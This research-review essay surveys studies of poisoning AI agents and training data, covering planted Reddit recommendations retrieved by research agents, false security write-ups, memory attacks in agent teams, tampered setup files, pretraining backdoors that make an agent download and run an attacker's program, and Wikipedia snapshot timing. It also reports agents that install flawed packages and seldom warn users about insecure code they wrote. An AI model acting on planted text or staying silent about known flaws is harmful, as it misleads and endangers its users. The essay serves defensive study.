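An agent drafting an entry for an answer platform usually relies on text that somebody else wrote. Several research teams have given agents false or insecure material and counted how often the agents used it. Most supplied the material directly, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) also measured how often agents would find it through their own searches.

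### Research agents that rely on the same few pages

A deep-research agent takes a question, runs many web searches and writes a report with cited sources. An attacker can't predict which searches the agent will run, but Zhang and colleagues found that different searches often lead to the same pages. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing antivirus software, to three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one of these pages for several different questions.

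The researchers chose topics where they expected community advice to appear, so the percentages don't describe web searches in general. Retrieval can also be unstable. OmniThink originally retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners, but in the main attack runs it never retrieved the target page for that topic.

The researchers placed software between each system and its search engine instead of posting anything online. Whenever the system retrieved a page they had chosen, the software added about 13 words to the search result. The added words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca.

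They then recorded three outcomes. Exposure means that the system retrieved the edited page, citation means that its report cited the page, and mention means that the report named the invented business or product. A report can cite the page for some other fact and never mention the invention. These are the results for an attacker who edits one page per topic:

| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
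|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the last column. For Co-STORM,

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's content, but that range covers only runs in which the system retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the fabrication.

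These figures assume that the planted words appear in the short extract that a search engine shows under each link, but someone who posts a comment on Reddit can't choose what the extract includes. Another test avoided this assumption by giving the systems whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. The researchers edited three pages per topic, although the abstract describes this test as poisoning an entire Reddit forum. The planted text typically made up less than 4% of what a system retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports mentioned the invention, as did 30–53% of reports for which the system had retrieved an edited page. An attacker therefore doesn't seem to need the planted words to appear in the search extract.

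The topic made a large difference. When Co-STORM retrieved the edited page, it mentioned an invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM never mentioned the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but each of these percentages comes from at most 22 questions.

OmniThink was the hardest system to manipulate, probably because it uses only passages that closely match the part of the report it is writing. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in every attack run, so the results are better evidence of how these systems gather sources than of how a current model would judge those sources.

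### Real attempts on supplement forums

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said people were already trying to plant text there to influence AI answers, and they changed their rules in response, according to a 404 Media report cited by Zhang and colleagues. This is evidence that people are attempting the attack, but not that an AI system has repeated the planted text to anyone.

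To estimate the possible harm, the researchers adapted 460 questions from posts on similar forums, mostly about substances with little reliable evidence. They tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved planted text for 99 of the questions, cited it for 97 and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of all questions.

Exposure was much lower than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were more varied and each planted comment could match fewer of them. When the system did retrieve the planted text, it named the compound 46% of the time, close to the earlier 51%. A rate of one report in ten might still be enough for an attacker selling a real compound.

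### Filtering what a research agent reads

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences on the agent's side, which matter because an agent's developer can't moderate Reddit. The simplest was to block eight platforms where the public can post, which stops any attack through those platforms but also removes the honest advice posted there.

Blocking only slightly lowered the measured quality of Co-STORM's reports. Their average score from another language model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585. These numbers barely support the abstract's claim that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers reply that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, and would hardly change if first-hand experience were lost. If so, nobody has measured how much blocking harms the reports, and the harm could still be small. A coding agent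 would probably lose more than a research agent, because the only fix for an obscure error may be on a site where anybody can post.

They also tried to detect planted text before the system used it. Some older attacks on AI systems add strings of near-gibberish, which a filter can recognise because a language model finds them hard to predict. The planted recommendations, however, were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removed unusual text would have been more likely to discard honest posts than planted ones. Even when detectors treated greater fluency as the sign of planting, the best one could tell a planted extract from a clean one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

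A language model could instead read each search result and judge whether it looks manipulated. The researchers estimated that checking only pages from public platforms would increase a system's model calls by 7–11%, but they did not report how many planted recommendations this would catch. A test would have been useful, because the defence is an obvious one and the extra calls seem manageable.

The remaining defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Manipulated reports closely resembled clean reports on the same question, with similarity scores of 0.86–0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. This comparison slightly overstates how hard manipulation is to detect, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. But the method would probably fail anyway, because adding one restaurant to a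 guide to Austin's restaurants changes little of the text.

### False claims that an agent can't check

An agent can often test a technical claim, unlike a claim about how the food at Sol Azteca tastes. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied how much such testing protects agents that look for security flaws in software. These agents search a collection of write-ups in which people explain how they found or exploited a flaw. The researchers added write-ups containing a false claim, for example that some protection made a real flaw harmless. Each of these took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

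Park and colleagues sort false claims by what the agent could use to refute them. For example, an agent might be checking whether strangers can read private files on a company's website and find a planted write-up with the false claim that they can't.

- The write-up may claim that the website's code asks every visitor for a password. The agent has the code and can look. The researchers call such claims code-verifiable.
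- It may claim that a well-known web framework blocks such requests by default. The website's own code doesn't settle this, but the model may have learned the answer in training. Such claims are knowledge-verifiable, and a newer model may reject one that an older model accepted.
- It may claim that the company's server blocks the requests when it is running. Neither the code nor the model's training reveals whether this is true. Such claims are runtime-dependent.

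The researchers used 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something that appeared only in the planted write-up.

The researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on selected challenges, with no correct write-up available alongside the planted one. The models adopted the false claim in all 23 tests. This shows that the problem isn't limited to one company's models, but because the researchers chose the challenges, it isn't a success rate for planted claims in general.

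Results varied more for the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging program. It adopted all seven runtime-dependent claims about vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the remaining claim, about the widely used database Redis, because it had information about how the relevant part of Redis worked. An older model had adopted that claim.

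Seven out of seven is a small sample. If agents adopted such claims only 75% of the time, the chance of seven adoptions in a row would still be

0.75⁷ ≈ 0.13

The levels also divide neatly in part because the researchers considered whether the model had adopted the claim when they assigned the real vulnerabilities to levels. The test would be stronger if other people assigned the levels before anyone ran the agent.

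Some of the claims labeled runtime-dependent may also have been easier to check than that label implies. In one challenge, the agent adopted such a claim when the researchers handed it the write-up. When it worked through the whole task with its usual tools, it found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. None of the agents tried the extra checks these claims need, such as identifying the exact version of an installed component or testing how it behaved. An agent that tried them might have rejected more of the claims.

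An answer platform will often hold claims of this sort. When a software update causes a new error, the models' training data is too old to cover it, and the platform may have only one answer. An adversary who posts first faces no competing answers when agents most need help.

### Asking agents to verify claims and compare sources

Park and colleagues also tested a prompt that told agents to separate claims they could check from those they couldn't. On five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, adoption fell from 100% to about zero.

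In those challenges, however, an agent that distrusted the write-up could work from the program's source code instead. The prompt gives an agent a reason to doubt a claim but no new evidence about whether it is true. If a programmer asks an agent to fix an error and the only available answer is planted, a doubtful agent may only be able to say that it can't verify the answer. That warning would still be useful if the programmer read it.

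Retrieving several write-ups also reduced adoption substantially when one of them was correct, but it failed when no correct write-up existed. The researchers give no figures for the reduction. An adversary could respond by planting several write-ups that agree with one another, or by building a good record before publishing a harmful one, but the researchers didn't test either tactic.

They recommend that an agent look for more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends on a single claim it can't check. This seems right for a command that could delete files or expose a server, but doing it for every small programming fix would produce more questions than users are likely to read.

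### A false claim saved as a past success

None of the planted text described so far came with a sign that someone else had found it reliable. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) comes closest to testing an "accepted" label. It studies teams of three AI agents that answer multiple-choice questions. Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and reconsiders, and then the team takes a majority vote. If the team is right, the system saves the whole discussion in a shared memory and shows it to all three agents as a past success when a similar question comes up.

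The attacker controls one agent in a team. On an early question, this agent helps the team reach the right answer but adds a false claim about a different question that the attacker knows is coming. The claim doesn't affect the current answer, so the team succeeds and the system saves the claim with everything else. Similarly, the tick on a Stack Overflow answer applies to the whole answer, including any false remark that its author added to a working fix.

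The table shows how often the attack changed the team's answer to the wrong one the attacker wanted. It gives results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on three sets of 100 questions, counting only the questions that the team answered correctly without an attack.

| Type of question | Attacker states the claim directly | Team retrieves the claim, attacker absent | Team retrieves the claim, attacker present |
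|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 4% | 23% | 33% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 18% | 60% | 80% |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 12% | 49% | 79% |

A false claim retrieved from the team's shared memory was far more effective than one the attacker stated directly, even when the attacker had left the team. In a question about which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease, an honest agent refuted the false claim when the attacker stated it directly. When the claim came from shared memory and the attacker urged the team to apply it, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but still followed the memory.

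This comparison changes more than the label, so it doesn't establish that agents trust anything with a record of success. The agents saw the retrieved claim before they had given any answer, whereas the other two agents saw a direct claim from the attacker only after they had answered once. The attacker could also plant the claim in up to three earlier discussions, so the agents might have read it several times. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would need to show agents the same saved discussion with and without the statement that the team had succeeded.

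The advantage of retrieval also depended on the memory system. Ahn and Chang repeated the test with G-Memory, which organises past discussions and shows agents a smaller selection of them. G-Memory retrieved a discussion containing the claim 51–58% of the time, compared with 87–100% for the basic memory. When the attacker was absent, the attack changed 10–18% of answers. On common misconceptions, it changed 14%, compared with 25% when the claim was stated directly. When the attacker was present and pointed to the retrieved claim, the success rate rose to 22–40%.

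The shared memory in these experiments contained discussions of at most ten earlier questions, so a planted claim had little competition. On a public platform with millions of entries, it would be harder to get an agent to retrieve the planted one. But the basic memory saved a discussion only if its answer matched a verified answer key. Stack Overflow has no such key, which could make an attack easier.

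Ahn and Chang also had a separate AI model audit the discussions afterwards. If every flagged attack counts as a failure, the basic-memory success rate with the attacker present falls from 33% to 16% on reasoning questions and from 80% to 46% on misconceptions, but only from 79% to 67% on medical questions. The researchers suggest that the auditor could spot claims that clashed with the team's reasoning but had trouble with medical facts it couldn't verify from the discussion. Human reviewers had a similar problem with MD5, which many missed because they didn't know it was unsafe.

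The audit would help only if the system withheld discussions until the auditor had read them. Ahn and Chang recommend checking each statement before saving it, instead of trusting all of them because the team succeeded. On an answer site, this might mean separating the lines of code that fixed the error from everything else the author wrote.

### Following a project's setup instructions

Agents can also receive bad advice from the project they are working on. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up Python projects and install the required packages. The researchers had altered the projects' instructions or other files to point to a misspelled package, an unknown package source or an outdated version with a published security flaw. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four products. The agents' instructions didn't mention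 security.

Every combination caught an obvious misspelling of a package name in at least 29 of 30 runs. Results were mixed for plausible variations, such as a name without its hyphen. Claude Opus 4.8 caught all of them, while the coding tool Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs.

The agents were much worse at noticing a suspicious source. When the instructions pointed to an unknown package server on the same computer, only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the problem every time. No other combination caught it in more than 3 of 10 runs. The nine combinations installed the outdated versions in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 often mentioned the security flaw, but only after installing the package.

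The product in which a model ran mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.8 caught the unknown server in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern when the server was on the internet, catching it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passed a test in one product will behave the same way in another.

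Every agent in every run refused one kind of bad instruction, a planted error message saying that a package was missing and should be installed. Many agents noticed that the project's documentation didn't list the package. Agents appear to be more suspicious of a program's output than of a project's own files. An accepted answer on a public site falls somewhere between these, since it comes from outside the project but the agent has gone looking for it, though no experiment here tested how suspicious agents are of such answers by comparison.

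Prompts about security helped, but only with the problem they described. Increasingly specific warnings about package sources raised detection of a hidden source from zero to 93% in OpenAI's Codex models, but did not help with outdated versions. A prompt about versions raised refusals by Sonnet 4.6 from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. Sonnet installed the package from the unknown server in all 10 runs and identified the problem every time someone asked for a quick security check afterwards, but by then the harmful code would already have run.

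Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks a package's name, source and version before an agent can install it. It blocked the attack in 10 of 11 scenarios and missed only the error message, which the agents had handled without it. They built it to catch these scenarios, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would block other attacks. The program wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, which seems tolerable.

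This kind of check is promising against planted answers because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer was. It also looks at how recently a package appeared, which might have exposed the fake Raydium package in the Stack Exchange campaign. It wouldn't detect an insecure setting in the answer's own code.

### Copying insecure code from the same project

Code elsewhere in a project can influence an agent even when nobody has told the agent to copy it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks in real C or C++ projects. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, and the researchers prepared a more secure and a less secure version of that code. The task was the same with both versions.

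All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 91% of runs with the secure version and 42% with the insecure one. The tests also included newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness isn't confined to older or smaller systems.

The effect was much smaller when the agent didn't need the existing code. In 96 other tasks, agents built a new web application alongside several finished, unrelated ones. On average, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure, than when there were none.

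When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the insecure code they had just written, the models identified the flaw 64–76% of the time. When asked to explain their choice, they usually attributed it to following similar code in the project. Without such a question, they seldom mentioned a problem, and the model that warned users most often did so in only 12% of cases.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the influence of existing code but didn't remove it. After a general reminder to write secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 100% of runs with secure examples and 68% with insecure ones. In the web application tasks, agents told to be careful with existing code also benefited less from good examples than agents told to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling good examples from bad.

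Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate planting, but they point out that an attacker could exploit the same behaviour. The result matters for answer sites because people paste answers into their projects, and an agent that has never seen the original answer may then base new code on the pasted code.

### Votes, moderation and commercial research systems

None of these experiments kept an answer the same while varying its score or whether it had an accepted-answer tick. The closest evidence comes from Silverfort, which made a single request to its own agent. The agent picked the skill with the inflated score.

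A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents a programming problem and an answer with a known weakness, then change only the tick or the number of votes. Suppose that 40% of agents use the answer without a tick and 50% use it with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

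runs with each version. (The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.) That is a lot of volunteers to recruit but not many agents to run. The result would help platforms decide whether to show agents these signals at all. It would also be worth testing whether a critical comment below the answer cancels the effect of a high score.

These experiments also had no moderation. The researchers put the planted material in place, and nobody could remove it. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long their recommendations would have survived on Reddit, or whether a search engine would have indexed them in time. If moderators removed nine out of ten planted comments before any agent could find them, Co-STORM's mention rate would fall from 31% to about 3%. But moderators might remove hardly any if the comments were as fluent and harmless-looking as the researchers intended.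 A platform could measure the removal rate by adding test entries to a private copy of its site and asking its own moderators to review them.

Bagmar and Saraf tested commercial coding products, but supplied the altered projects themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because that would have meant publishing false information on the live web, which they considered unethical. They only counted the sources that these agents cited in answer to the same 176 questions. Pages from public platforms made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research.

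OpenAI's system may therefore be a much harder target, or it may read such pages without citing them. Researchers could investigate this with harmless posts, as Zenity did when it counted how many agents on Moltbook followed a link. An invented fact in such a post would show whether a research agent had read and believed it, but the researchers would have to take the post down afterwards.

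## Experiments with models trained on planted content

A model can also pick up planted text during training, and deleting the original entry afterward doesn't undo what the model learned. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Planted text can enter at either stage, but the attacker may wait months for a result and can't be sure which models will learn from it.

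### An edit that lasts until the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated programs from copying its live site and publishes regular snapshots of its articles instead. A false edit therefore enters the snapshot if it is present when the snapshot program copies the article, even if an editor undoes it minutes later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and estimated how often an attacker could get a false edit into a snapshot this way.

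At the time of the study, English Wikipedia took a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one took nearly a day but copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they also found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

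From these measurements, they estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. That would require editing every article once, and Wikipedia would block the attacker's accounts long before then. For a single article, the attacker would have an average chance of about one in 15 per attempt and could try again at the next snapshot. The chance is probably higher for a subtle edit, because the reversal times come only from edits that somebody noticed. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from under 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits, so none of these figures comes from a real attack.

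The same reasoning should apply to copies of Stack Overflow, although this study didn't cover them. Anyone who copied the site for a dataset during the few days the pytoileur answers were online would still have those answers.

### What dataset builders have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a badly timed edit would be about

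1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and add corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors made about half of their reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the corrections would remove most vandalism. The delay wouldn't help with an edit that looks correct and goes unnoticed for a month.

Some datasets, mostly of images, are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files from those addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what later users receive. In 2023, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets would have cost $60. The remedy is to publish a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that users can detect whether the image has changed.

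According to the 2024 version of the paper, builders of six datasets have since added hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download program. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also reject images with harmless changes such as resizing, which gives builders a reason to leave them out. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

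### How much planted text gets through

Most other web text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers convert the pages to plain text and discard those that look like spam or poor writing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive this process. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, and 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to text. Only 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

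0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, so an attacker who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so neither number accounts for spam filters or moderators. They also didn't report a separate figure for programming sites, whose pages may pass quality filters more often than the average web page.

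Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in the Common Crawl web archive. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly an attempt to influence language models. Material in the archive may not have passed any developer's filters, but the audit also reports signs that models had absorbed some of it.

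### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents mattered much more to an attack's success than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, which would make models with larger datasets harder to attack.

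Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and otherwise wrote normally, when the training data included 250 of these documents. The attack failed with 100 documents.

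The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%. One person could produce that many documents.

This result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something complicated and harmful. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since the model doesn't have to get anything right, and users would notice it immediately. The researchers also tested these models after pretraining, without the post-training that a commercial model receives. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour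 requires more documents.

### Planting a command in an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server whenever it encountered a trigger. They planted documents only in the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works by typing commands. This post-training included examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks.

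The planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. For some models, the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. For others, it was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

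| Model size (parameters) | Folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one test makes the results look worse than a single attempt would. If an agent had an 8% chance of issuing the command each time, it would do so at least once in 32 attempts with probability

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

The researchers reply that an attacker needs only one success and that an agent in daily use will meet the trigger many times. This argument is reasonable for the folder path, which could come up every day at the target company. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have no reason to suspect them.

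The wording of the planted documents made a large difference. Documents that stated the harmful rule as a fact, in the style of a manual or forum answer, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger produced only 3.2%. This is worrying for answer sites, where people expect technical prose.

But 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that produced gibberish. When the researchers planted only 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests. They trained only one model at that level and tested only the rare string, so the folder path might work better. The evidence so far suggests that planting a useful command takes many more documents than planting gibberish.

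### Whether later training removes the effect

Results differ on how well post-training removes planted behaviours. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. After post-training, triggers could still make models write gibberish or repeat private instructions, and the models still favoured certain products and false facts. Only a trigger meant to make them answer dangerous requests no longer worked, probably because post-training specifically teaches models to refuse such requests.

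Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that post-training removed more of the added preference in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models were more likely to issue the planted command after post-training.

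The two studies covered overlapping model sizes, so size alone can't explain this. The type of behaviour may matter more. Post-training changes how a model answers everyday questions, including those about companies, but it may leave a rule unchanged if the rule's trigger doesn't appear in the new data. If so, a planted claim that some library is "more dependable" might fade while a hidden command survives. No experiment has compared the two in the same models.

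The effect of planted text may also depend on when it enters training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a trigger early in post-training, and later training on clean comparisons between answers deactivated it. Hu and colleagues planted a trigger in pretraining, and it survived training on similar comparisons almost unchanged. The two studies planted different behaviours, so this is at most weak evidence that timing matters.

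### Models that write code

The obvious worry for an answer site is a model that writes insecure code on demand. In most recent studies of this, researchers plant examples in the data for fine-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches by example. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes training examples designed to make a model write vulnerable code when it sees a particular coding style. The user would trigger this by writing code as usual. In *SafeTune* (2026), two models that design computer hardware produced the attacker's hidden flaw in 94% and 96% of tests after training on unfiltered data.

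These attackers had far more control than someone posting on a website. The dataset in *Poison with Style* contained equal numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. Planting a few hundred answers among millions would be a much weaker attack, but also harder to find. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) notes that the statistical traces many defences rely on become more visible as the share of planted data grows.

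Hu and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining could teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each program. Such flaws would be harder to defend against than a fixed command. Software that checks commands before they run can block a fixed command, whatever triggers it, but would not detect that a security check is missing from 200 lines of new code.

### Trust signals as filters for training data

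Stack Overflow promotes the contents of its agent platform to AI laboratories as useful for "fine-tuning, alignment, and evaluation". The offer makes sense because agents' mistakes and the solutions that worked are hard to invent realistically. The entries also come with votes and confirmations, which a laboratory with more entries than it needs could use to keep only the most trusted. This is an inference, since Stack Overflow's announcement doesn't say how laboratories would choose entries. None of these experiments trained a model on text selected by votes.

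Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, and that the builders of one large dataset didn't apply their filter for toxic text to Wikipedia articles. Text planted on a trusted site may therefore face fewer checks than the same text elsewhere.

If the number of planted entries matters more than their share, a filter helps only to the extent that it removes planted entries. Suppose a platform has a million entries, 400 of them planted, and a laboratory keeps only entries with several confirmations. Perhaps 20% of honest entries qualify, but 70% of planted ones do, because their author has arranged some of the confirmations and the visible code works. The laboratory would discard about 800,000 entries and still keep 280 planted ones. A filter that removed 90% of planted entries would leave only 40, however many honest entries it kept.

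These numbers are invented, and 250 isn't a known danger level for fine-tuning. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Keeping only accepted answers would probably be a poor way to filter out insecure code. In the Java answers that Chen and colleagues studied, accepted answers were almost as likely to be insecure as the rest. A model trained only on accepted answers could learn to write insecure code even without an attacker.

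Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, or discard them. On Stack Overflow, discarding comments would also remove many of the warnings about insecure answers. It might be safer to train on answers together with their comments, and to leave out recent entries until people have had time to object. Platforms could also send laboratories a list of the entries they have since removed, with reasons. Laboratories could then keep those entries out of the next model's training data and test the current model for their effects, though this wouldn't repair the current model.

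## What theory says about making reputation expensive to fake

Votes and confirmations work as a filter only if faking them costs an adversary more than a planted entry earns. An attack pays when

*R* × *a* × *V* > *I* + *E* + *q* × *L*

On the left, *R* is the number of people who read the entry before someone removes it, *a* is the adoption rate and *V* is what one adoption is worth to the adversary. On the right, *I* is the cost of the accounts, *E* is the cost of earning reputation with them, *q* is the chance of being caught and *L* is what the adversary then loses.

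All the numbers in this example are invented. A planted answer gets 40 readers a day for 300 days, or 12,000 in all, and 2% of them adopt it. Each adoption is worth $5 to the adversary, so the answer earns $1,200. The adversary pays $50 for ten accounts and spends $250 worth of time building their reputation. Detection has a 50% chance of happening and would cost the adversary $200 in lost accounts and other deleted entries. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

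| Change | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | $400 | $800 |
| Accounts cost ten times as much | $1,200 | $850 | $350 |
| Reputation takes twice as much work | $1,200 | $650 | $550 |
| Detection is certain, but no faster | $1,200 | $500 | $700 |
| Warnings halve the adoption rate | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Reviewers remove the answer after 30 days | $120 | $400 | −$280 |

Only fast removal makes this attack unprofitable. One reason is the starting values of I and E. Accounts were an eighth of the cost, so even a tenfold rise in their price adds only $450. Another is that the terms on the left of the condition multiply, so cutting any of them by 90% cuts the income by 90%, while the terms on the right add up to a fixed sum that the adversary can spread over several answers. If the same accounts planted four answers at no extra cost, removal after 30 days would still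 leave a profit of $80, unless finding one answer led reviewers to the others.

The condition describes an adversary who wants money and takes a little from each of many victims. In the Raydium campaign, however, emptying one wallet may have paid for the whole operation. Whoever was behind the XZ Utils backdoor apparently wanted access to computers, and may have been willing to pay far more for it than any programming site could charge.

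### Why accounts are hard to match to people

To raise *I*, a site has to stop one person from opening many accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central operator, can't reliably tell real members from fake ones created by one attacker. Without a trusted authority, members can either test newcomers themselves or rely on other members to vouch for them, and an attacker can exploit both methods.

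A test has to require work that one computer can't do for many members at once, such as solving a difficult puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the honest member with the slowest computer, so an attacker who rents a machine 200 times as powerful can pass as 200 members. The network must also test everyone at the same moment, which a site that accepts new accounts every day can't do. Otherwise, the attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same machine to pass under another, without limit.

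Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose a network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for. Ten attackers who get in can vouch for any number of fake members. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with a weak computer can exploit the rule by presenting a different identity to each group of ten. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker could get 100 identities admitted this way.

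Stack Overflow and GitHub have central operators, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a solution for them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate fake identities completely. It adds that the authority must make sure nobody gets two certificates, and that Douceur doesn't explain how. Asking for an email address doesn't achieve this. Checking passports would come closer, but would drive away people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

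Douceur also warns about relying on an authority without noticing. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so its security depended on how other organisations assigned them. A proposed change to internet addressing would have undermined that security. A platform that lets people sign in with a GitHub account depends on GitHub in the same way, and the fake-star campaigns suggest that GitHub lets in a great many fake accounts.

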